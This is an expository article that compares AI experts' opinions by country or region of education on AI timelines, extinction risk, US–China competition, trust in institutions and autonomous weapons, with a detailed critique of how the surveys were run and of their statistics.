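# National patterns in expert opinion on AI risk, compute races and autonomous weapons

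## What counts as an expert's country, and what is being compared

Governments draw on forecasts and recommendations from artificial intelligence (AI) specialists in many countries when they write laws and negotiate treaties. On some questions, specialists' answers seem to vary by country, but few studies have set out to measure this. Most of the evidence is a by-product of surveys on other topics, in which splitting the answers of several hundred AI researchers by region leaves national groups of twenty or thirty people. A reader of such figures needs to know who counted as an expert, how the study assigned each expert a country, and how much can be concluded from so small a group.

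The comparison covers three subjects. The first is harm from advanced AI, from accidents and misuse up to human extinction. The second is competition between states, above all the United States and China, over AI and over compute, the computing power (mainly advanced chips in data centres) used to train and run AI systems. The third is lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action once activated. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, asked about all three in one questionnaire (the "2019 governance survey" below), which 524 machine-learning researchers answered at least in part in September and October 2019.

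AI risk, compute races and autonomous weapons call for different kinds of judgement. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5% is making a forecast, and events could in principle count against it. A view on the race for compute mixes checkable facts, such as how many chips a country makes, with guesses about a rival government's intentions. Whether an army should own a weapon that picks its own targets is largely a moral and legal question. Two national groups may therefore disagree about chips because they have seen different evidence, but they could disagree about weapons even if they shared all the evidence.

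### Who counts as an expert

On harm from advanced AI, the experts are usually people who publish AI research. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues wrote in October 2023 to researchers who had published in 2022 at six leading conferences and journals, and 2,778 replied. The study is part of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, a series that the Berkeley group AI Impacts has run since 2016. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents know AI research but may lack skill in forecasting and may know little about the non-technical forces that also shape the technology.

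Other studies use different criteria. For *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (2019), Krafft, Young and colleagues recruited through mailing lists and kept anyone who called themselves an AI researcher or had published at one of five conferences, which left 98 people in their first survey and 86 in their second. The 111 "AI experts" in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) needed only graduate coursework in machine learning or a year of professional work, so Grace and colleagues would not have invited many of them.

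On competition between states, the people with relevant knowledge are more often security scholars, who study deterrence, escalation and arms control, and people who follow the chip industry. On autonomous weapons, they are partly military officers, who know how forces use weapons under fire, and partly lawyers and diplomats. "Expert" is also an official term in the Geneva talks on such weapons, held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (Anews, 2026) reported that in November 2026 the member states gave a "group of governmental experts" two years to develop an international instrument. Delegates to such a group generally present their government's position, so differences between them are differences between governments and are weak evidence of what each delegate privately believes.

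Press coverage tends to blur the distinction between speaking for a state and speaking as an expert. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) quotes Brazil's ambassador alongside Max Tegmark, a machine-learning specialist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who founded the Future of Life Institute. The ambassador represented one of the seven states that had proposed opening negotiations on a rulebook, while Tegmark did not represent any state.

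So no single group can stand in for the rest. A machine-learning researcher can say with authority whether an image classifier is likely to fail in fog, but that expertise gives no special insight into whether a navy would rely on it anyway or whether Moscow would sign a treaty against it. If a survey of American researchers and a set of statements by Russian diplomats disagree, the difference could come from their countries or their professions, and we can't separate the two using those sources alone.

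### Four meanings of "country"

A Chinese citizen might take a first degree in Beijing and a doctorate in Pittsburgh, then join the California office of a Chinese company. She would count as Chinese by citizenship, first degree and employer, but as American by workplace. MacroPolo's *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*, which explains how the Paulson Institute's think tank traces the careers of leading AI researchers, has separate entries for the country of first degree, graduate school, current workplace and employer's headquarters. A researcher who works in the United States for the Chinese company Tencent gets "USA" for workplace and "China" for headquarters.

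Researchers' web pages list degrees and jobs but seldom citizenship, so analysts use the first degree instead, which Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, call "a rough proxy for country of origin". MacroPolo (2019) had started more crudely, picking 69 people at random from 1,087 conference authors with Chinese surnames and then looking up each one's education.

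Grouping experts by where they studied gives very different results from grouping them by where they work. In the 2019 governance survey, 39% of the respondents whose first degree the team could trace had earned it in Asia, while only 12% of respondents worked there. Even if everyone working in Asia had also studied there, roughly two thirds of the Asian-educated group must have worked elsewhere. Sheehan and Zhuang report the same pattern for 675 researchers with papers at NeurIPS 2019, one of the field's main conferences.

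| Sample | Region or country | Share by first degree | Share by workplace |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zhang and colleagues, 524 respondents, 2019 | Asia | 39% | 12% |
| | Europe | 29% | 33% |
| | North America | 27% | 54% |
| Sheehan and Zhuang, 675 NeurIPS authors, 2019 | China | 29% | 11% |
| | Europe | 17% | 10% |
| | United States | 20% | 59% |

Zhang and colleagues looked up the country of people's first degrees in public records and could not find it for 15% of them. They took the country of research from respondents' own answers and inserted it into some of the questions. A researcher with a Chinese first degree and a job in Seattle would therefore be asked whether researchers in the United States should build autonomous weapons for the American military, but the team would count the answer under China in its breakdowns by country. Very few respondents worked in China. The team put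 questions about trust in the American or the Chinese military only to people who did research in one of the two countries, and ten of the 126 answers came from China.

A "Chinese" opinion in this survey is therefore mostly the opinion of people who left China. They may differ from those who stayed, and few of them return quickly. Sheehan and Zhuang followed up 100 researchers with Chinese first degrees who were studying or working at US-headquartered institutions in 2019. In 2025, 87 of them were still at US institutions and ten had moved to Chinese ones. But the wider pool of researchers has changed. Among authors at NeurIPS 2022, nearly half had a Chinese first degree, and the share working at Chinese institutions had risen from 11% to 28%. Surveys of the same conferences a few years apart can therefore reach quite different mixtures of people.

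Many surveys report only a respondent's undergraduate region, the part of the world where they took their first degree, and surveys draw the regional borders differently. MacroPolo puts Russia and Iran in Asia and lists the United Kingdom separately from Europe. An "Asian" average can also hide disagreement between countries, for example between Indian and Chinese researchers.

### National difference and national bias

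A national difference is a gap between the average answers of experts from different countries, whatever its cause. A national bias is a national difference that arises because experts favour their own country or its interests, not because they have better information.

Grace and colleagues, for example, asked when high-level machine intelligence would arrive, meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents with a first degree in Asia expected it 11 years earlier than all other respondents combined. This is a national difference, or strictly a regional one, but it is not evidence of bias, because an early date does not obviously favour any country and the groups might differ in age, research area or how they read the question. Favouritism would be a serious possible explanation if Chinese and American experts each predicted that their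 own country would develop such machines first, and neither group knew more than the other about the laboratories involved.

Bias can also exist without a visible gap. Experts from two countries could lean in opposite directions on separate questions and still have the same average, or they could lean the same way against a third country.

### How to read the survey figures

A *sampling frame* is the list of people who could be invited to a survey. For the 2019 governance survey, it consisted of researchers who had papers in 2018 at NeurIPS or ICML, another leading conference, plus a group who had papers there in 2015 and had taken part in an earlier survey. It left out Chinese and American engineers who build military drones but publish nothing, however expert they are.

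The *response rate* is the share of invited people who answer. Grace and colleagues began with about 21,800 names and found email addresses for 20,066, of which 1,607 failed. The remaining 18,459 addresses produced 2,778 replies, a rate of 15%. Zhang and colleagues had 524 replies from 3,030 people, or 17%. A low rate biases the results only if the people who answer think differently from those who do not, which nobody can observe directly. Zhang and colleagues did look up 446 people who had not replied, and found that 43% of them had a first degree from Asia, against 39% of respondents, a gap small enough to be chance. But academics were clearly over-represented, at 80% of respondents against 68% of non-respondents.

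A comparison of countries should use the same kind of average for each. The *mean* is the sum of the answers divided by their number, and the *median* is the middle answer when they are ranked. The two can differ widely. When Grace and colleagues asked 1,321 researchers how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity, the median was 5% and the mean 16.2%, because a minority gave very high figures. In a national group of 20, one person who answers 100% instead of 5% raises the mean by almost five points but usually changes the median little. The median is therefore often the safer choice for small groups.

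The *standard error* measures how far a sample average is likely to lie from the average of the whole group. For a simple mean, it is the standard deviation of the answers (a measure of their spread) divided by √n, where n is the number of people who answered. A sample a quarter of the size therefore has twice the standard error. As a rule of thumb, the true average lies within two standard errors of the sample average in about 95 samples out of 100.

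Small subgroups make national comparisons imprecise. Zhang and colleagues showed each respondent only five of 13 problems in AI governance, so only 159 people rated the importance of managing risks from US–China competition, on a scale from 0 to 3. The standard error of the mean rating was 0.07 for the whole group, 0.18 for the 17 people with a Chinese first degree, and 0.12 for the 39 with an American one. The standard error of the gap between those two subgroups is √(0.18² + 0.12²), or about 0.22. Their mean ratings would therefore have to differ by more than about 0.4 points to rule out chance with much confidence. The standard error also does not account for bias from a sampling frame that left out people who should have been included.

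### Who relies on expert opinion

Bodies that collect expert advice for many governments already take nationality into account. The UN General Assembly appointed a 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in February 2026. According to the United Nations, no more than two members may share a nationality, and the panel's remit excludes military uses. Members serve in a personal capacity, but the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records that Ukraine objected to the expert Russia had nominated, citing close links with Russian institutions, including a role in managing a leading state-owned bank. A limit on nationality does not address that kind of objection, which concerns the expert's employer.

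The *International AI Safety Report*, a regular review of the science, instead has an advisory panel with one nominee each from 29 nations, the UN, the EU and the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, *International AI Safety Report 2026*). The more than 100 experts who contributed to the report had full discretion over its content. The nominees include both academics and government officials. On the UK government's list of panel members, updated in July 2025, Brazil's nominee is a university professor and Canada's is the government's Chief Science Advisor.

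Such arrangements guard against mistaking the views of one region's experts for those of experts in general. More than half of the respondents to the 2019 governance survey worked in North America, so a headline about what "AI researchers" think largely reflects the views of people working there. The danger is greater when the subject is a rival country. If the US government hears only American specialists on China's intentions, and the Chinese government hears only Chinese specialists on US intentions, both could be mistaken and neither would have an adviser likely to notice.

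An adviser who had consulted experts only in countries that favour a ban on autonomous weapons might well have expected a mandate for a binding treaty in November 2026. A month earlier, 163 states had backed a General Assembly committee's call to negotiate an instrument on these weapons, according to a Red Cross (ICRC) count reported by Anews. But the Geneva convention works by consensus, so any of the 128 countries that have ratified it can block a decision. The November conference ended without a mandate, and according to CNA the opposition came from large arms producers such as Russia and the United States.

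## Forecasting surveys of AI researchers, by region

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI has hundreds of people in each regional group, while the 2019 governance survey had a few dozen. Katja Grace of AI Impacts led the survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's method, the paper on the 2016 edition was the 16th most discussed paper in the world in 2017. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* covers the 2024 edition.

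AI Impacts kept most questions the same across editions, so readers can follow one forecast over time. The table gives the year by which respondents as a whole saw a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI).

| Edition | Respondents | Where they had published | 50% chance of HLMI | Answers to that question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 352 | NeurIPS, ICML | 2061 | 259 (before data cleaning) |
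| 2022 | 738 | NeurIPS, ICML | 2060 | 461 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | NeurIPS, ICML and four other venues | 2047 | 1,714 |

Grace and colleagues report that in all three of these editions, respondents with a first degree from Asia expected HLMI sooner than respondents with a first degree from North America. The difference was statistically significant each time, meaning that a gap of that size would seldom arise by chance. Three results in the same direction are better evidence than one, although the samples overlap somewhat because many researchers have taken the survey more than once. The paper gives the direction of the gap for 2016 and 2022 but no regional dates, and the 11-year figure describes only 2023.

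The editions differ in how AI Impacts recruited people. In 2022 it wrote to a random half of the researchers who had published at the two conferences in 2021, because it was sharing the address list with another survey. About 17% replied, and 73% of those finished the questionnaire. In 2023 it wrote to all authors from six venues, offered each $50 or an equivalent donation, and kept the invitation vague to avoid especially attracting people with strong views on AI risk. The response rate fell to 15%, but 95% of respondents finished. Adding four venues seems to have made almost no difference to the HLMI forecast, since the 50% dates differed by about three months between people who had published at the original two conferences and people who had not.

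The 2022 date may appear elsewhere as 2059, the figure Grace (2022) first reported in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*. Later changes to the code and data cleaning moved it to 2060. Grace also wrote that the timeline had become about eight years shorter since 2016. This refers to the wait, which fell from 45 years to 37 over six years, so the calendar date moved only about two years earlier.

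### How the surveys arrive at a date

Each respondent provides three pairs of years and probabilities. Half receive the probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and estimate the number of years until each is reached. The other half receive the dates (10, 20 and 40 years ahead) and estimate the probability for each. The published date is neither the average nor the median of the years respondents name.

Grace and colleagues then fit a smooth curve to each person's three points, using a family of curves called gamma distributions. Write Fᵢ(t) for the probability that respondent *i* gives to HLMI being feasible within *t* years. The group's curve is the average of the individual curves,

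F(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) / n,

and the headline forecast is the value of *t* at which F(t) reaches 0.5. For the whole 2023 sample this was 24 years, hence 2047.

This method gives sceptics a good deal of influence. Some respondents wrote "never" or "infinity", and Grace and colleagues recorded those answers as 100 million years. The curve of a respondent who gives that answer throughout stays close to zero for the whole century. If a fifth of a group does so, the other four fifths must average 62.5% before the group's curve reaches 50%, because 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. Two regions could get different dates even if their typical members agreed, because one region had more people who doubt that HLMI will ever arrive. Readers can't tell from the dates alone whether most of one group expects HLMI sooner or the other group has a larger minority of doubters.

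### The 11-year gap in 2023

In the 2023 answers on HLMI, 624 respondents had a first degree from Asia, 499 from Europe, 414 from North America and 72 from elsewhere. A gap of 11 years between groups of this size is unlikely to be due to chance.

The curve for the whole sample is a weighted average of the regional curves, so its 50% date for HLMI, 2047, must fall between the Asian group's date and the date for everyone else. Since the Asian group's date is 11 years earlier, it must lie between 2036 and 2047, and the date for everyone else between 2047 and 2058. About 100 respondents have no recorded region, which could shift these limits slightly.

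Grace and colleagues also compared respondents by citation count and time in the field, and found that neither had a significant effect on predicted HLMI dates. These groups had only 36 to 65 people each, which would make a gap of 11 years much harder to detect, so the result doesn't show that seniority is irrelevant. The paper presents each characteristic separately, so its comparison by region doesn't adjust for differences in age or research area.

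The 2023 regional figures cannot show whether researchers in China expect high-level machine intelligence to arrive sooner than researchers in the United States do, because "Asia" covers many countries and refers to where people studied, not where they work.

The regional gap looks smaller beside other differences in the same data. Respondents who filled in years gave a 50% date 17 years away, while those who filled in probabilities gave one 34 years away, so the form of the question mattered more than region did. AI Impacts assigned the two forms at random, which should have spread them evenly across regions. A separate question asked when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people, which ought to mean nearly the same thing as HLMI, but the pooled date was 2116, 69 years later than the date for HLMI. Respondents evidently did not have a precise date in mind,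 so a difference of a decade between two groups should carry less weight.

The change between editions is also about as large as the regional gap. The pooled date moved 13 years earlier between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. A different regional mix cannot explain all of this change, because even if AI Impacts had dropped every respondent with an Asian first degree from the 2023 sample, the date would have been 2058 at the latest, compared with 2060 in the 2022 survey.

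This matters when comparing separate surveys from different countries. If one team had surveyed Chinese researchers in mid-2022 and another had surveyed American researchers in late 2023, the Americans could easily have seemed to expect HLMI a decade sooner, even if the two groups had agreed with each other throughout. Comparing countries within one edition of a survey avoids this problem because everybody answered within the same few weeks.

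### More hope, and more fear of extinction

The Asian group's answers about the consequences of advanced AI seem to conflict. In the 2023 edition, almost all respondents (2,704) were asked to assume HLMI will exist and divide 100% among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Each respondent also saw one of three direct questions about human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The first (1,321 answers) was about how likely future AI advances were to cause this, the second (661 answers) about how likely human inability to control advanced AI was to cause it, and the third (655 answers) about how likely future AI advances were to cause it within 100 years.

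Grace and colleagues give these medians by region of first degree:

| Median probability (%) | Asia | North America | Other |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extremely good | 15 | 10 | 10 |
| On balance good | 30 | 25 | 25 |
| More or less neutral | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| On balance bad | 10 | 15 | 17.5 |
| Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction) | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Extinction or disempowerment, asked directly | 10 | 5 | 5 (Europe) |

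The columns for the five outcomes don't add up to 100 because each outcome's median answer can come from a different person. For the same reason, adding 15 and 30 doesn't give the Asian group's median for good outcomes combined. But both "good" rows are higher for Asia and the "on balance bad" row is lower, so the Asian group was very probably more hopeful on this question.

The order of the regions therefore depends on the measure used. Respondents with Asian first degrees were the most optimistic about good outcomes, level with the others on extremely bad outcomes, and the most pessimistic when asked directly about extinction. These results could support either the claim that Asian researchers are less worried about AI than Americans or the claim that they are more worried.

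Someone who expects AI to change the world enormously might, without contradiction, give high probabilities to both flourishing and extinction and little to the outcomes in between. In the whole sample, 64% gave some probability to both extremes. But this can't be the full explanation, because the difference shows up only in the direct question. On the five-way question, the Asian median for extremely bad outcomes was 5%, the same as everyone else's.

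The sample as a whole gave higher answers to direct questions. The mean probability was 9% for an extremely bad outcome on the five-way question and 16.2% for extinction or disempowerment on the first direct wording. One plausible reason is that respondents to the five-way question must divide a fixed total between extinction and four other outcomes, while the direct question presents extinction alone. A somewhat stronger effect among people educated in Asia would produce the pattern in the table, but the published results do not test this explanation.

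A simpler explanation is that the difference between 5% and 10% is smaller than it appears. People tend to answer such questions with round numbers, so a group's median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few members answer differently. In the pooled data, 47% of respondents gave 10% or more on the first direct wording, and the median was 5%. On the second, 51% did so, and the median was 10%. The share giving 10% or more may have differed between the Asian and North American groups by no more than these four percentage points, or by a lot more.

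The regional means would help settle this, and they would be fairly precise. On the first wording, the standard deviation was 23 percentage points, so the mean for a group of 500 people would have a standard error of about one point (23/√500). But Grace and colleagues give only regional medians for this question, and they don't say which of the three wordings these come from or how many responses each is based on.

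The Asian group's earlier dates for HLMI may explain little of its greater worry about extinction. The third wording covers only 100 years, so an earlier arrival leaves more of that period for something to go wrong, but this effect would be weak for a group whose 50% date is 2047 or earlier. The other two wordings have no time limit, so the date matters only to respondents who think an early arrival is more dangerous, for instance because it leaves less time to prepare. That view is common in AI safety, but it fits badly with the Asian group's greater hope on the five-way question.

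It would be worth recomputing the regional medians before relying on them, because two tables in the same appendix seem to conflict. Both split respondents by how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. In one, 71% of those who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance, so that group's median should be above 10%. In the next, the median for respondents who had "thought more" is 5%. If the two tables describe the same people, one of them must be wrong, though this doesn't show that the regional figures are wrong too. Grace and colleagues have put the anonymised answers online, and AI Impacts has since published a reanalysis of the 2023 data with open-source code.

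The evidence that regions differ on timing is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they differ in fear of extinction. The timing gap appeared in the same direction in three editions, and the regional groups were large in 2023. The extinction gap comes from a single edition and a question whose wording is unspecified, and a small shift in answers could have produced the difference in medians. The evidence that the Asian group is more hopeful about good outcomes is stronger than that for the extinction gap but weaker than that for the timing gap, because several rows of the table show the same pattern but all come from one edition.

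### Forecasts since 2023

These regional figures are all three years old, and expectations have changed since. In its headline for the 2024 results, AI Impacts described the 1,580 researchers' view of advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". Its short summary doesn't include a new date for HLMI or any regional figures, so the 2024 results can't yet be compared with the 11-year gap.

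On Metaculus, an online platform where anyone can register predictions, the median date for the first general AI system also moved earlier, from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025, according to figures that Grace and colleagues cite. The question differs from the one in their survey, and most of the forecasters are probably not AI researchers, so the two series are not interchangeable. Still, it would be unwise to quote 2047 as AI researchers' current view. The regional gap may well have narrowed if everyone has moved towards earlier dates, since the Asian group had less room to move, but that is speculation until someone publishes newer figures by region.

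The Forecasting Research Institute started a newer source of expert forecasts, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), in June 2025. Its organizers ask more than 300 specialists and 60 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions in earlier tournaments, for predictions about AI every month. Panels like this are better than occasional surveys for comparing groups, because the same people answer repeatedly and researchers can eventually check their predictions against what happened.

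LEAP's first results compare forecasts from its four groups of experts: computer scientists, people in the AI industry, economists and people who work on AI policy. Of 408 comparisons between pairs of these groups, 32 (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference, compared with about 5% expected by chance. Knowing an expert's profession was therefore very little help in predicting their forecasts on these questions.

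It is not known whether comparing members by nationality would be more informative. The Institute described its panel by profession and employer but did not give members' countries. The employers it named suggest a strong American presence, since the five leading AI companies on its list (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Nvidia) are all American-owned and most of the policy organisations are American too. The Institute also weighted its sample of the general public to match the US population, and several of its early questions were about the United States, such as the share of the country's electricity that AI will use in 2030. American experts might do better on such questions just because they know the country. A comparison by nationality would need enough members from other countries to form a group, and some questions that give no country's experts an advantage.

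## Surveys on trust, US–China competition and military work

The 2019 governance survey covered whom researchers trust, what work they would refuse to do, and rivalry between the United States and China. Its national groups are small, so some gaps that look large in the averages are hard to distinguish from chance.

### How the 2019 governance survey worked

The 524 researchers who answered Zhang and colleagues' survey took a median of 17 minutes, and one in ten won a $250 gift card in a lottery.

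Each respondent saw a random selection of five of the 13 governance problems, five organisations from a list of companies, governments and international bodies, and two of three kinds of military work. The people who rated one problem should therefore resemble those who rated any other, but each governance problem would have reached only about 200 people even if everyone had finished the survey.

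When calculating averages, Zhang and colleagues replaced missing and "don't know" answers with the overall mean, which pulls national averages towards each other and makes opinions look less spread out than they were. They published breakdowns by background but withheld individual answers, because the field is so small that an outsider might recognise a respondent. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether, for instance, the Chinese group was younger than the European one and whether age explains part of a gap between their answers.

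### Managing competition between the United States and China

Respondents rated how important it was for technology companies and governments to manage each problem carefully over the next ten years, from 0 (not at all important) to 3 (very important). Most problems averaged around 2.5, including mass surveillance, treaties on autonomous weapons, and value alignment (making AI systems safe, trustworthy and consistent with human values). Reducing the risks of US–China competition scored lowest by a wide margin, at 1.77.

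| Place of first degree | People | Mean rating of US–China competition | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All respondents | 159 | 1.77 | 0.07 |
| China | 17 | 2.26 | 0.18 |
| United States | 39 | 1.90 | 0.12 |
| Europe | about 40 (estimate) | 1.59 | about 0.14 (estimate) |
| Asia, including China | 47 | 1.84 | about 0.13 (estimate) |

The estimates in the table assume that Europeans made up the same share of these 159 people as of the whole survey. They also assume that opinions varied as much within each group as in the full sample, where the standard deviation was about 0.9 (0.07 × √159).

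A breakdown by region alone would have missed the high Chinese rating. The Asian group averaged 1.84 and the American group 1.90, which looks like agreement. But 17 of the 47 people in the Asian group had Chinese degrees, and taking them out gives a mean for the other 30 of

(47 × 1.84 − 17 × 2.26) / 30 = (86.5 − 38.4) / 30 ≈ 1.60.

The rest of the Asian group therefore gave almost the same average as the Europeans. "Asia" combines one group that rated the problem higher than the Americans did and another that rated it lower. The regional forecasts in the Expert Survey on Progress in AI could hide a similar split.

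The meaning of a high rating is less clear. Zhang and colleagues point out that respondents may have thought the risks of US–China competition were real but doubted that careful management by companies and governments would help. Someone who thinks governments caused the rivalry might therefore give a low rating. A high rating also doesn't show that a respondent favors either country, because a person can want the competition managed without wanting either side to win.

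Researchers with Chinese degrees may also have had more at stake personally, because tension between the United States and China could affect the visas and job prospects of Chinese researchers working in the United States. Zwetsloot, Zhang and colleagues note in *The Immigration Preferences of Top AI Researchers*, a companion report from the same survey, that half of the US AI workforce was born abroad. This explanation is a guess, since the question about governance problems did not ask respondents for their reasons.

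Ratings of US–China competition differed about as much by profession as by country. In a 2018 survey, 2,000 American adults rated US–China competition 2.52 on average. The mean for researchers with American first degrees was 0.62 points lower, while the Chinese and European groups of researchers differed by 0.67 points.

### Correcting for 39 comparisons

A gap is usually considered statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. Comparing each pair among China, the United States and Europe on 13 problems gives 39 comparisons. Even if the three groups agreed about everything, chance would produce about two significant gaps on average (0.05 × 39 ≈ 2).

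The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. The limit becomes 0.05/39, or about 0.13%. To meet it, a gap has to be about 3.2 times its own standard error, where a single comparison needs a ratio of about 2. These are the results for US–China competition, using the estimated standard error for Europe:

| Groups compared | Gap in mean rating | Standard error of the gap | Ratio |
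| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| China and Europe | 0.67 | 0.23 | 2.9 |
| China and United States | 0.36 | 0.22 | 1.7 |
| United States and Europe | 0.31 | 0.18 | 1.7 |

None of the three gaps is statistically significant after the correction. The two that involve the United States are not significant even before it, and Zhang and colleagues also report no significant difference between the American and Chinese groups. The gap between China and Europe is significant only before the correction.

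The gap between the European and Chinese groups on preventing mass surveillance remains after the correction. Surveillance was among the five problems that researchers rated highest. When most answers cluster near the top of a scale, they usually vary less, which makes a gap of a given size easier to detect. But the correction can't fix problems with the sample, so the result is still weak evidence about AI specialists inside China.

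Bonferroni is a strict test, and one could fairly object to correcting for all 13 problems here. US–China competition is the only one on which almost anyone would have looked for a national difference before seeing the data. If only its three comparisons count, the limit is 1.7% and the required ratio is about 2.4, so the gap between China and Europe passes. That would be a good reason to repeat the question with more Chinese respondents, but with only 17 people in one of the groups, it is weak evidence of what Chinese researchers think.

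The same calculation limits what the survey can show about value alignment or treaties on autonomous weapons. If opinions on those problems varied as much as opinions on US–China competition, a gap between the Chinese group and either of the others would have to be about 0.7 points to remain statistically significant after the correction. The overall averages were near 2.5 on a scale that stops at 3, so one group would probably have to rate the problem far below the rest. A smaller national difference in support for weapons treaties could easily go undetected.

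### Trust in companies, governments and armed forces

For the questions on trust, respondents imagined that an organisation could strongly shape the development and use of advanced AI. They then rated how much they trusted it to do so in the public's best interests, from 0 (no trust at all) to 3 (a great deal). Because respondents were assuming the organisation had this power, their ratings mainly reflect trust in its intentions.

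Researchers gave their highest ratings, above 2, to scientific associations and to research bodies run jointly by several governments, such as the physics laboratory CERN. The European Union averaged 1.98 and the United Nations 1.74. National governments scored fairly low and armed forces lower still. Respondents who did research in the United States gave the American military 0.73, while the American public gave it 1.56.

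Researchers with American first degrees trusted the Chinese government, the Chinese military and three Chinese companies (Tencent, Baidu and Alibaba) significantly less than researchers with Chinese first degrees. Zhang and colleagues do not highlight a similar gap in trust in the American government or military, but the groups were small enough that they could have missed one. The comparisons for the two militaries are the least certain, because the team asked fewer people about them and asked each person about only one.

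Researchers with Chinese degrees trusted both Western and Chinese companies more than researchers with American degrees did, so the ratings can't be explained simply by each group trusting its own side and distrusting the other. Researchers with Chinese degrees may think better of large companies in general, or they may just tend to choose higher numbers on a scale.

But a habit of choosing higher numbers would raise the ratings of Western and Chinese companies by about the same amount and leave the gap between them unchanged. That gap was smaller among people with Chinese degrees than among people with American degrees, and a difference this large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times. So the two groups differ in how they compare Western companies with Chinese ones, beyond any general difference in trust. This could reflect favouritism in one or both groups. It could also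 reflect knowledge, if people who grew up with Tencent's products know more about how the company behaves. The ratings have no correct answer against which to check either explanation.

### Military work

The survey asked whether respondents would support or oppose other researchers doing three kinds of military or intelligence work, on a scale from −2 (strongly oppose) to 2 (strongly support).

| Type of work | Mean | Strongly opposed |
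| --- | --- | --- |
| Lethal autonomous weapons | −1.3 | 58% |
| Surveillance tools for intelligence agencies | −0.3 | 20% |
| Military logistics | 0.5 | 6% |

On average, researchers weakly supported helping an army move supplies and clearly opposed helping it build weapons that select their own targets. In a separate survey, AI professionals in the United States were more opposed to battlefield uses of AI than to other military uses.

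Respondents who opposed a kind of work also said what they would do if their own organisation took it on. Among opponents of work on lethal autonomous weapons, 75% said they would avoid working on the project and 42% said they would resign or threaten to. Those who would resign or threaten to made up 31% of all respondents, which implies that about three quarters of respondents opposed the work at least somewhat (0.31/0.42 ≈ 0.74). A quarter of all respondents said they would speak out to the media or online.

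Respondents can threaten to resign in a questionnaire without consequence, so these figures probably overstate how many would leave. However, some employees have protested against military work. In 2018, some 3,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, in which the company was developing computer vision for the US Department of Defense, and Google decided not to renew the contract. In the 2019 survey, 59% of respondents supported that decision and 9% opposed it.

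The order of the three kinds of work was generally the same whether respondents had earned their first degree in China, the United States or Europe. This is reasonable evidence that the distinction between weapons and logistics isn't specific to one country, but weaker evidence that national groups oppose autonomous weapons equally strongly. About 350 people would have seen the question on weapons, and if the national shares were the same as for US–China competition, fewer than 40 of them had Chinese degrees and fewer than 90 had American ones. The published percentages imply a standard deviation of about 1, so those two groups' averages would have to differ by roughly 0.4 points before chance became an unlikely explanation.

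A more basic problem with reading these answers as national opinions is that the question was about the military of the country where the respondent worked. Most China-educated respondents were therefore not judging work for the Chinese military, and they might have judged it differently. A survey testing for national loyalty would have to ask everyone about both the US and Chinese militaries.

### The University College London survey

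The 2019 governance survey had one general question on the priority of AI safety, and 68% of respondents wanted it to be higher, compared with 49% in a similar 2016 survey that defined AI safety differently. A much larger survey from University College London (UCL) covers researchers' worries more fully. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analysed answers from 4,260 people in what they believe is the largest survey of AI researchers so far.

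The team collected 43,325 AI papers posted between January 2020 and February 2024 on a preprint server, where researchers share work before journals publish it. It emailed 99,516 of the papers' 165,226 authors, chosen at random. The survey ran from 20 June to 22 July 2024 and offered no payment. This pool of authors includes more people who apply AI in other sciences or study its effects on society than a list drawn from two machine-learning conferences.

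O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, but this counts everyone who began the questionnaire. About 5.3% of the people invited finished it, and the team used answers from 4,260 people, or 4.3% of those invited. All three rates are well below the 2019 governance survey's 17%, so people with strong opinions could be more over-represented.

According to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society*, 54% of respondents expected more benefits than risks, 33% expected them to be about equal, and 9% expected more risks. Asked to pick harms from a list, 77% chose misinformation, 65% the use of personal data without consent and 59% cybercrime. Respondents agreed less about speed, with 29% saying AI should be developed as quickly as possible and about four in ten disagreeing.

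Another question asked for the one thing about AI that worried people most, in their own words, and 3,718 replied. No single concern dominated:

| Main worry | Share of answers |
| --- | --- |
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Geopolitics | 0.2% |

O'Donovan and colleagues present the low figure for existential risk as a corrective to AI safety's attention to long-term dangers. They also criticise the Expert Survey on Progress in AI for treating researchers as having special insight into the future. But the two surveys are compatible. A researcher can think there is a 5% chance that AI will cause human extinction and still worry more about fake news, which already exists.

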